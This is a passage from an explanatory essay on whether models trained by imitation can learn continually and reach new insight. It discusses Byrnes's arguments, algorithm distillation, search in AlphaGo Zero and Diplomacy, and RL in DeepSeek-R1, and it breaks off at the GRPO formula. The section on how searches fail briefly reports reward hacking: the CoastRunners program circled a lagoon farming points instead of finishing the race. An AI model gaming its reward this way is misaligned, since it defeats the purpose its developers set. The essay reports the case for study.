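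This route comes closest to a new insight among those that involve no search, because the pattern could be one that nobody had stated and that people could not get by routinely combining known facts. However, the model might never put the pattern into words, in which case a person or another program would have to extract it. Cunningham knew of no clear example in 2023. To look for one, researchers need a model whose training text stops before some discovery, so they can check whether the model predicts it.

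## Whether imitation can reproduce the way people learn

A model trained to imitate people acquires its knowledge during training, and its weights stay fixed afterwards, whereas people go on learning. An astronomer, for example, could notice an odd pattern in the positions of Venus, study it for ten years, and come to think about planets in a new way. In a March 2026 LessWrong post titled "You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn", the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitation can't reproduce this process.

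Continual learning means improving for as long as a system exists. Byrnes thinks that people discussing language models often reduce it to keeping track of information, which a longer context or better notes can help with. He uses the term to mean building new knowledge on top of old. He says no set of notes would turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert without the 20 years in between.

### A learner that watches another learner

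Byrnes's main example is the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. It starts with random weights and adjusts them as it plays to better predict the score each move will lead to. Suppose developers train a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict this program's next move at every stage as the program learns Breakout over a million updates. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

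Byrnes grants that copying a snapshot of such a program is easy, but he doesn't expect the frozen copy to keep improving over the next ten million moves and arrive at strategies it had never seen, as the original would. The original stores what it learns in its weights. The copy's weights are fixed, so it can store new learning only in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its context. To keep improving, it would have to run a second learning algorithm inside those activations, with its own network and update rule.

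An ideal learner could do this. Solomonoff induction is a theoretical procedure that treats every computable algorithm as a possible explanation of its data. Given a long enough record, it would settle on the deep Q algorithm itself and could then run it indefinitely. Training a transformer can find only algorithms that a transformer of that size can compute, and it settles on the weights that best predict the record. Byrnes thinks the true algorithm is far beyond what such a transformer can compute, so when he says a learner can't do this, he means one that people could actually build.

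Byrnes makes the same distinction for people. A language model can imitate "Joe today", and it can imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, because other people have written about category theory. Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate the process that changed Joe during that month, at least not well enough to continue it for years into a field nobody has written about.

In another discussion, Byrnes proposed a test. A model would receive records of AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing itself, as it improved from beginner to a rating of 2500. The model, with its weights frozen, would then have to continue the improvement to 3500. Byrnes is confident that it would fail. His opponent thought a future imitation learner could succeed if allowed to play about as many games as AlphaZero.

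Byrnes says his argument doesn't show that language models are stupid or that they can't reach superintelligence. He also leaves aside how much of the ability of leading systems comes from imitation. He thinks a frozen model might match what people learn in one minute, since they don't learn much in that time.

A commenter pointed out that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many updates it can carry out in one pass, however it was trained. Byrnes agrees that his argument applies as much to models trained by RL as to those trained by imitation. It is about any system meant to do all its later learning with fixed weights.

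### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes considers a hypothetical language model whose training text excludes linear algebra and everything derived from it. He predicts that, given several linear algebra textbooks in its context, the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books or develop the subject further.

His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A reader who has never seen a matrix can't understand a sentence about multiplying by an elementary matrix to perform a row operation. A transformer produces each token in one pass through its layers, and each layer can use only what lower layers have computed. To say something useful about eigenvectors (directions that a matrix stretches without turning), the model would first have to work out what a matrix is, then how to multiply matrices, and so on. If, for example, it had 100 layers and needed ten for each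 new concept, it would run out after ten concepts. For the next token, it would start again at the first layer with the same weights. A person would need weeks with the same books, but by the end her brain would have changed and she would understand the sentence immediately.

A commenter replied that a model can get around this limit by writing. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so later passes can start from a conclusion reached in the last layers. Once the model had roughly worked out what a matrix does, it could write an explanation using concepts it had already learned and build on that. The commenter compared the stored activations for such a passage to updated weights.

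Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain explanations of this kind. The model's notes only add more tokens to the textbook, and the model still has only one pass to make sense of them each time it writes a token. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model with no linear algebra in its weights, even if the text included the notes that Arthur Cayley made while inventing matrices in the 1800s.

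The commenter still thought such a text might exist for a near-future model. RL could teach the model to write explanations suited to its own lower layers, to try several, and to notice when one wasn't working. But the commenter agreed that current models are bad at this and that RL would be an inefficient way to teach it.

Both sides accept that writing adds serial steps, but they disagree about how much understanding a written note can carry. A model can pass information from its last layer back to its first only by choosing one token at a time. This isn't an obstacle in the Game of 24, because a note such as "leaving 4, 6" contains all that the next step needs. It isn't known whether notes can do the same for a whole field. Joshi and colleagues proved that copying can teach any procedure someone can carry out in full on paper, but this doesn't settle the question. Byrnes accepts that a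 model could carry out any computation step by step without understanding it, but he doesn't consider that a realistic way to do mathematics.

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote. He cited indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars a year that developers spend on pretraining data, and reports that models fall back on familiar concepts during very original work. Both would also be true if models learned moderately well from their context. Another commenter objected that eight-hour programming tasks require some learning, since the programmer has to understand unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks just by recombining what they knew. He may be right, but by that reasoning almost any success on an ordinary task could count as recombination. A fair test has to withhold a whole field from the training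 data, which is possible with models trained only on old texts.

### Learning rules inside fixed weights

Fixed weights do allow some learning. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, the method that training programs use to adjust weights. In their tasks, a model sees examples of inputs x₁, x₂, … with answers y₁, y₂, … that follow a linear rule y = Wx, and must predict the answer for a new input x. Starting from W = 0, one step of gradient descent gives the prediction

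(η ÷ N) × the sum, over the N examples, of yᵢ × (xᵢ · x),

where η is the step size and xᵢ · x measures how closely an example's input matches the new one. A linear attention layer, a simplified version of the attention layers in language models, also adds up values from earlier tokens weighted by how well they match the current one. With suitable weights it computes exactly this sum.

Suppose the examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, the new input is 3, and η is 0.2. The first step predicts 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3. A second step raises the prediction to 4.5 and a third to 5.25, approaching the correct answer, 6. Each additional layer can carry out another step. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on random problems of this kind, it learned weights equivalent to those they had worked out by hand. They expect this to explain only a limited part of how real models learn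 from context. Byrnes himself cites the result as evidence that a frozen model can imitate a small number of weight updates.

Imitation can also teach such a model a rule for RL that it applies with fixed weights, at least when the rule is simple and the problem is small. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, trained transformers to mimic a teacher on small random problems. They proved that this training converges on the correct update rule if the problems are varied enough and the weights start close enough to the right values. In their experiments, the trained models also performed well on problems they had not seen.

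How well an imitation holds up over longer runs seems to depend on the rule it imitates. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, trained transformers to imitate three algorithms, and all three copies closely matched the originals. On longer runs, the copy of Q-learning, the method behind Byrnes's Atari example, got worse by more than the other two did. Another of the three was the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule for choosing among slot machines, which favours machines that have paid well or that the player has rarely tried. UCB needs only counts and totals, which a model can add up in any order.

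Q-learning improves one estimate by using another. If a reward lies five moves from the start, the basic version learns the value of the last move on its first successful run, the value of the move before it on the second, and the value of the opening move only on the fifth. Each update depends on an earlier one, and a fixed stack of layers is poorly suited to long chains of dependent updates. Wu and colleagues give a general design for building a learning algorithm into a transformer, in which the number of layers can grow in proportion to the number of steps. A cleverer design might need fewer layers, but growth at that rate would make a million updates infeasible.

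### Algorithm Distillation

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, reports the experiment closest to Byrnes's example. The researchers ran an RL program separately on many tasks and saved everything it did while learning, from its first clumsy attempts to its final, skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the actions, observations and rewards before it. The context covered several attempts, so the transformer could predict well only if it accounted for the program's improvement. To test the transformer, they froze its weights and let it act on a new task.

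One task, Dark Room, has a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal. The player knows its own position, gets a reward on reaching the goal, and returns to the centre after 20 steps. The transformer trained on 2,000 learning histories. On a task with an unknown goal, it explored, found the goal and reached it more reliably on later attempts. It needed a context spanning two to four attempts to become nearly optimal. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, mostly failed to explore or improve. A harder version, with a hidden key and a hidden door, had 6,561 possible tasks. Fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training, but the first transformer was still nearly optimal on a set of mostly unseen tasks.

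The transformer learned in fewer steps than its teacher, although the teacher ended up slightly better. The speed doesn't show that the transformer had found a better way to learn, because the saved histories it imitated made the teacher's improvement look fast. The teacher had pooled the experience of up to 100 copies of itself playing in parallel, but each history followed only one copy. Keeping only one attempt in ten from a history had a similar effect.

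*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a LessWrong post that Byrnes cites, offers a simpler explanation of the results. The transformer may have learned little more than to move around at random until it gets a reward and then go back to that spot, which works because the goal stays in the same place from one attempt to the next. According to the post, the expert-trained model failed because every attempt in its data ended in a reward, so its data had no examples of what to do without one.

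One of the DeepMind experiments fits this explanation less well. The researchers trained a transformer on histories of UCB playing ten slot machines, in which the odd-numbered machines nearly always paid better. The test favored the even-numbered machines instead, but the transformer still learned nearly as well as UCB. It must have copied something more general than where to find the reward. However, the task lasted only 100 plays, and UCB is the sort of rule that transformers copy easily.

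Byrnes asks for a stricter test, in which researchers cut off the records well before the teacher finishes learning and then see whether the student does better than anything in them. Laskin and colleagues ran their teachers until they had mastered their tasks, so their results can't show whether a student would pass. When they filled the transformer's context with mediocre play, it improved until it was nearly optimal, but it had seen excellent play toward other goals during training. When a commenter offered *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) as counter-evidence, Byrnes replied that none of the learning curves in its opening figure showed the student outdoing the teacher it had watched. Another commenter trained a small network to imitate 50 steps of UCB and reported that it kept learning until the 100th. This is the right kind of test, but UCB is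 again a rule that is easy to extend.

The mathematics of the method suggests what to expect. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, show that a perfect student would choose its actions with

p(action | history) = the sum, over possible tasks, of p(task | history) × p(teacher's action | history, task).

The student infers which task it probably faces, then does what the teacher would do at that point in the teacher's own learning. It therefore inherits the teacher's weaknesses. In the key-and-door task, the teacher was a poor learner, and its students earned less reward than models whose developers had supplied the best actions or a target score. The formula covers only histories like those in the records and does not specify what the student will do after the records end.

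Ma and colleagues made more progress on memory. Their system compresses older experience into a small, fixed set of vectors. In one test, they interrupted a slot-machine task with a run of useless steps. A standard model with a short context lost what it had learned and had to explore again, while theirs retained it, even when the interruption was four times as long as in training. People also have to adapt when the world changes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that histories from tasks that never change may not teach a model to detect change.

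### Changing the weights during use

Developers could instead let the weights keep changing. Researchers long worried that training a network on something new would erase what it had already learned, but large pretrained models forget much less than small ones, according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a 2026 overview. The overview describes a greater weakness in cumulative learning, in which each new skill makes the next one easier to learn. One remedy it discusses is context distillation, in which a model makes predictions after reading a document and developers then train it to make the same predictions without the document. Doing this often, or separately for each user, is expensive.

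Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026, makes such updates much faster. A second network reads the document and produces a small set of added weights without a separate training run. A commenter offered it as evidence that language models are catching up with human learning. Byrnes liked the idea but said it wasn't continual learning in his sense, which requires new knowledge to keep building on itself.

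Context distillation is imitation learning in which the model copies its own predictions. If the model can't make sense of a linear algebra textbook in its context, a model trained to copy those predictions won't understand it either. Ordinary training on the textbook's words is also imitation, but it doesn't have this drawback, and it is how language models first learned linear algebra. Imitation can therefore teach a model a new field if its weights can change and someone has written the field down.

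A system that writes its own material, chooses some of it and trains on the result is harder to classify. Byrnes would attribute its learning to the code that gathers data and updates the weights in a loop, not to imitation. The training step may still be imitation, but choosing what to train on by how well it works is search. Some updates during use involve no imitation. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has used RL on its users' sessions to update its model as often as every five hours.

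Imitation might also help to find the learning rule. Byrnes's opponent in the chess discussion suggested a system that changes its own weights as it runs, using a rule chosen to make it behave and learn like a particular person. Byrnes agrees that this could work in principle if someone first wrote down a family of learning algorithms that included the human one. In practice, he says, even ambitious searches for learning algorithms have had to determine only about 100 bits of information, a tiny amount compared with the code for a complete algorithm.

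Byrnes also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights, but he declined to argue the point and said that time would tell. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it looks. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The 2026 overview, however, finds that, as continual learners, language models are weakest at cumulative learning. It adds that a system may not need to learn a new field as efficiently as a mathematician does to reach a new insight in it, and that language models appear to have reached some new insights already.

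## How search finds what no one has recorded

Imitation learning needs a record of something worth copying. Search can work without one, as long as it has a way to test what it produces. Every form of search repeats three steps: variation produces different candidates, evaluation measures how good each one is, and selective retention keeps the better ones as starting points for more variation. The psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought in much the same terms in 1960. The forms of search differ mainly in how blindly they vary candidates and how abruptly they select among them.

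### Evolving an answer

Suppose an evolutionary program starts the Game of 24 with four random arithmetic expressions, each using 4, 7, 8 and 8. It scores each expression by how far its result is from 24 and varies it by swapping one of its three operations for another.

| Candidate | Value | Distance from 24 | Closest value after one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 + 8 + 4 | 27 | 3 | 19 |
| 8 + 8 + 7 − 4 | 19 | 5 | 27 |
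| 8 × 4 − 7 − 8 | 17 | 7 | 31 |
| 8 × 7 − 8 − 4 | 44 | 20 | 24 |

A program that kept only the three candidates closest to 24 would discard 8 × 7 − 8 − 4, the one that can reach 24 in a single step. Changing its last minus sign to a multiplication sign gives 8 × 7 − 8 × 4 = 24, and one of the nine possible operator swaps does this. Many evolutionary programs therefore choose survivors by a weighted lottery, which gives poor candidates a small chance of surviving. Many also use crossover, which joins part of one candidate to part of another.

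None of these changes relies on knowledge of arithmetic. The program could find an answer that nobody has thought of, but it uses most of its computation on candidates that anyone who knows basic arithmetic would reject.

### Tree search with a learned guide

Search wastes less effort when something that has learned from experience suggests where to look. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, plays Go in this way. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each legal move (the policy) and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win (the value). Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which follow possible lines of play from the current position. At every step, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a simulation picks the move with the highest

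Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) ÷ (1 + N).

Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, and c sets how much the program explores. Everything after Q is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little testing. Here are some invented numbers after 100 simulations, with c = 1:

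| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.25 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The policy gives C only a 5% chance, but the search has tried C just once, so the next simulation follows C. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. If the value is 0.6, C's average rises to 0.3 and its total to 0.47, and the search returns to C. If the value is −0.6, C's total falls to −0.13 and the search returns to A.

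After the last simulation, the program chooses its move according to how many visits each one received. When the game is over, training adjusts the network to reduce, for each position,

(z − v)² − the sum, over all moves, of π × log p,

where z is the actual result, v is the forecast, π is a move's share of the visits and p is the policy's probability for it. (A further term keeps the weights small.) The part with the logarithm is the pretraining penalty, with the search as the demonstrator. AlphaGo Zero therefore learns its moves by imitation, but it imitates a stronger player than its network alone, namely that network plus 1,600 simulations. If C ended up with 900 of the visits, training would push its probability from 5% toward 56%, and later searches would start from there.

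The researchers added variation by mixing random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the policy at the start of each search, so that any legal move might be tried. They also selected among whole networks, using a new version to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current one.

### Reinforcement learning as gradual selection

RL can run the same loop without a tree. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used it this way in an earlier program, AlphaGo, described in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. Their policy gradient method multiplied each change to the network's weights by +1 after a win and −1 after a loss. The rule was otherwise the same one they had used to train a network to copy human moves. The multiplier made the network more likely to repeat its own moves from games it won and less likely to repeat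 those from games it lost.

RL selects more gradually than evolution, shifting probabilities a little at a time instead of keeping or dropping each candidate. If each round of training multiplies the odds of a good move by 1.1, a move that starts at 1% takes about 48 rounds to reach 50%. The probabilities serve the same purpose as a population in evolution, and they can also lose variety as they concentrate on a few moves.

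AlphaGo's reinforcement learning (RL) network won more than 80% of its games against a network trained to imitate human moves. Yet AlphaGo played better when the imitation network proposed the moves for its tree search. The researchers presumed this was because people choose a diverse set of promising moves, whereas RL optimizes for the single best one. The RL network was still the better basis for predicting the result of a game.

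### Sutton on creativity and discovery

A model trained only to copy can vary its output, but Richard Sutton argues that it can't select from it. He made the argument in a June 2026 talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery", which The Decoder covered in *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. Such a model produces text or images that resemble its examples. When the output is good, that is usually because the examples were good. Sutton argues that when the output is really new, only chance can make the new part good. If somebody has asked for a fact, people call the new part a hallucination. A model may still hit on a good new idea, but the idea "flickers away and is lost" because the model can't tell it from its bad ones.

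The missing evaluation can come from a person who picks the best of several images, or from a clear goal such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs. Sutton credits several systems that have such a test with "true creativity and true discovery". His examples include AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), AlphaProof (which writes formal proofs) and the coding agent Claude Code. He criticizes "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that don't evaluate their own output as they run.

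A model that has learned a rule can apply it to a case nobody has tried, so its output isn't always either new by chance or good by copying. For example, a model that has learned long addition can add two 30-digit numbers that no one has added before, and its answer will be new and will be right because of the rule, not luck. The number-puzzle model of Gandhi and colleagues and the fact-joining models of Abreu and colleagues gave new answers of this kind. AlphaFold, one of Sutton's own exceptions, learned mostly from protein structures that experimenters had already determined, and it predicts structures that nobody has measured. It also estimates how reliable each prediction is, but it learned to do that from known structures too.

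Sutton's premise is therefore false as a claim about everything new. It is more plausible as a claim about new insight, which routine steps can't produce. Even there, learned parts could combine into something good more often than by chance. Better copying makes good new ideas more frequent. Evaluation lets a system keep even a rare one, and this part of Sutton's argument doesn't depend on the premise.

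A model can learn to evaluate at least partly by copying, as when GPT-4 rated its own positions in the Game of 24. Sutton's argument allows for this, because a model that rates its own work as it runs is no longer "ordinary". But that exception covers most leading systems of 2026, which were trained with RL and can check their work. The argument is about what copying can do by itself, and it gives little reason to doubt that these systems can make discoveries.

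Some of Sutton's later statements were stronger. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" when he left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab in July 2026. Days later, according to Jin Yezi (2026) in the Chinese outlet Yicai, he told a conference that language models can't judge their own behaviour because they have no goals and no reward, and that learning from human data can't generate new knowledge. He again cited AlphaProof as evidence for learning from experience, although AlphaProof also began by imitating human text. In an interview Jin published two days after that report, he regretted the field's eight-year turn to human data but welcomed AI agents as a turning point.

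In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton was more conciliatory, saying that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends" and do not conflict in principle. He also pointed out that AlphaGo has the rules of its game and a proof system has the rules of logic, so both can work out what each step leads to. An agent in the physical world must learn such a model before it can plan with it, and Sutton said no system yet does both. That overlooks MuZero, a 2019 successor to AlphaZero, which learned to predict the consequences of moves and planned with its predictions. Sutton's co-founder Khurram Javed made the narrower claim that no system plans with abstractions it has discovered for itself. That is harder to refute, since MuZero still looks ahead one move at a time.

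Sutton also wants the three-step loop to operate inside the network. Ordinary training starts from random weights and gradually uses up their variety. His method, continual backprop, keeps adding units with new random weights, and ordinary training then tests whether they help.

### Go with and without human games

Board games gave researchers an unusually clear way to compare copying with search. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 began with imitation. One network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on an online server. It was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. A second network started with the first one's weights and was trained further by reinforcement learning. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000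 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only to copy human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

Self-play also supplied data that human records could not. When the researchers trained a network to predict winners from human games, it memorised the games. Its error was 0.19 on positions from games it had trained on and 0.37 on positions from other games. They then had the RL network play itself and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. After training on these, the network had an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so it was almost as accurate on positions it had not trained on.

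AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It began with random weights and the rules and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0.

To compare the two ways of learning directly, the researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games for three days. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero (54.3% against 49.0%) and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The test put imitation at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the network had learned from amateurs' games. One trained on professionals' games would presumably have played better, but in 2017 there was no record of anyone playing as well as AlphaGo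 Zero.

Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master gives a better idea of what human games add to a search. Master had the same learning method and network design as Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-made features. It beat leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. After that much training, the human games were evidently not needed and may have been a handicap, though the hand-made features could also explain the difference.

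| Player | Learned from human games | Searches during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (beat Fan Hui) | yes | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo (beat Lee Sedol) | yes | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | no | yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | no | no | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating fell by over 2,000 points when it played its network's preferred move without searching. But the network alone still came within 100 points of the program that beat Fan Hui, which had searched using 176 graphics processors. Training had stored much of what AlphaGo Zero's searches found in the network's weights.

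After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its play showed the basics of territory and influence. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern that people learn early, only late in its training. It also found corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. In Boden's terms, the professional sequences were new to the program, while the unknown variations were new to history. Those variations also qualify as new insight, since no record contained them and the program was given no examples to recombine.

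AlphaZero extended the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it passed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in under two. The times were short largely because 5,000 specialised processors generated the games. In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its learned guide made up for searching nearly a thousand times fewer positions. Stockfish had a fixed minute per move and only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, which probably made the match more one-sided.

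The researchers used the same method to train AlphaZero on each game, but they trained a separate network for each, and what it learned in one game was of no use in another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

Self-play also suits RL unusually well. A player facing a copy of itself wins about half its games, the rate at which each result provides the most information. The opponent improves along with the player, so the games get harder without anyone having to set new problems. Theorem proving has no such opponent, and a system attempting a hard theorem may get nothing but failures to learn from.

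### Copying the results of a search

A chess network from 2024 shows that one system can learn by imitation what another found by search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the positions from 10 million games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave about 15 billion estimates. They trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. In play, the network chooses the legal move it rates highest, without looking further ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

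The network did no search, but it learned from Stockfish, which did, so the result is little evidence about copying people. It does show that a network can learn to do almost by reflex what its teacher does by deliberating. AlphaGo Zero's network learned in a similar way, but from its own search, which kept improving. Stockfish stayed the same and remained stronger than the chess network. Choosing the most likely human move can remove scattered errors, as it did for the models that outplayed the people they copied, but it can't reveal the consequences of moves that nobody investigated. Stockfish's estimates also covered moves that people had not played.

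### Diplomacy and human partners

Self-play does less well when success depends on cooperation. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of Europe, all moving at once and needing each other's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data. It became superhuman at a two-player version of the game.

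With seven players, DORA's results depended on who the other players were. One agent that had learned from human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed when it played with six of those agents. DORA had apparently settled on its own conventions, which worked well only among players who shared them.

In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player with an ideal strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. A group can drive on the left or on the right, but left-side drivers can't learn which side another country uses by practicing among themselves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this would be true even with unlimited computing and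 memory. Self-play among agents free to invent a language would almost certainly not produce English.

Their solution anchors the search to a model of human play. Each player tries to maximise

expected score − λ × D(its own policy, the imitated human policy),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and λ sets the cost of departing from human habits. At the optimum, the probability of a move is proportional to

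human probability × exp(expected score ÷ λ).

Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and a second move 10% of the time, and the second scores 0.1 higher. The agent chooses the second move 11% of the time with λ = 1, 23% with λ = 0.1, and 94% with λ = 0.02. During planning, the researchers' agent, Diplodocus, assumes that players have a range of λ values but acts on a low one itself, so in effect it expects humanlike play and looks for good replies to it.

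Diplodocus entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, where each game had one program and six people. Its two versions had the highest average scores among players with more than two games. An agent that started from a copy of human play and then trained by ordinary self-play still drifted away from human conventions.

The anchor helps an agent fit in with people, but it also makes the agent less likely to find something they haven't thought of. A move that people never make has a human probability of zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. A brilliant move with a human probability of one in a million needs a very large advantage in score before the agent will consider it.

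### How searches fail

Every search needs a verifier, and building one took some work even for Go. Under the usual human rules, the score isn't well defined if play stops before the players have settled their borders. Players can agree on who owns which territory, but a program needs a score for any final position. The AlphaGo Zero researchers therefore used a stricter scoring rule during training. A historian's explanation or a new scientific concept is much harder to score. A system can use a model's ratings instead, but if the model learned to rate ideas from people, it may give low scores to the same unfamiliar ideas that they would reject.

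A verifier doesn't help if the search never produces anything worth rewarding. A Diplomacy player often has more than 10^20 possible actions in a turn. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, only two of Austria's actions would dislodge a key French unit, and a random choice would find one about once in a million tries. Sampling uniformly at random worked badly for DORA, so the researchers took actions that already looked good and changed the orders of a few neighbouring units. A small change to a good plan is far more likely to be good than a random plan is.

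Another remedy is to give partial credit. DreamerV3, a program that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without copying human players, got a point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond. Whoever chose those milestones had to know the route, so human knowledge entered through the score instead of examples.

A search can also find a way to score well without reaching the goal. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. A more powerful search makes this problem worse. If one candidate in a million exploits a flaw in the score, a hundred attempts will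 almost certainly miss it, while ten million will almost certainly find it.

A program's success against itself can also be a flawed measure of its skill. Researchers found in 2022 that KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained by self-play, would lose large groups of stones to an encircling trick that had rarely come up in its own games. Skilled human players learned the trick and beat KataGo too.

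Finally, an accurate score can point the search in the wrong direction, as in the number puzzle, where the worst of the four candidates was the only one a step away from 24. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied this problem in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze where the route to the exit first led away from it, while a dead end ran close to it. When they selected the robots that finished nearest the exit, evolution filled the dead end with robots and solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs. They then ignored the exit and selected robots that finished where few others had been. This "novelty search" solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs.

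Novelty search worked because the walls left the robots few ways to do anything new without learning to navigate. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep reaching new places forever by wandering into empty space, and novelty search lost nearly all of its advantage. Most fields have a lot of this kind of empty space. Almost any random string of symbols is new to mathematics, so a search that rewards novelty there also needs some way to tell which new things are interesting.

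## What reinforcement learning adds to a model trained by imitation

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model has to learn by imitation before it produces anything RL can reward, so RL's contribution is hard to isolate. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only helps it use its existing ones more reliably.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek came close to testing RL alone with R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the model went straight from pretraining to RL, without imitating worked examples in between. The researchers left out human reasoning traces partly because good ones are scarce and often omit reflection and checking. They also suspected that copying people would limit the model to human ways of reasoning.

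During training, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required layout but did not score the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. Both final scores are above the average for human competitors. The reasoning traces grew to thousands of tokens, and the model checked its work and changed its approach more often.

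R1-Zero's base model, though, had already been trained on many reasoning traces. Its pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The DeepSeek researchers think this exposure let the base model generate plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Neither problem lowered its reward, which did not depend on the reasoning. The model was also weak at ordinary writing. For the final model, R1, the researchers therefore first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand traces in a conversational style, then applied RL, a larger round of fine-tuning and more RL. They also added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance.

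| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese school olympiad 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
| R1 after the first traces | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| R1 after RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| R1 after more fine-tuning | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% |

The traces made the model's output more readable and the model better at following instructions. They don't seem to have made it better at mathematics, since the final R1 scored barely higher than R1-Zero on one contest and well below it on the other.

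### How GRPO uses failures

DeepSeek trained both models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of the studies below also use. The model writes a group of attempts at the same question, and the program gives each attempt an advantage:

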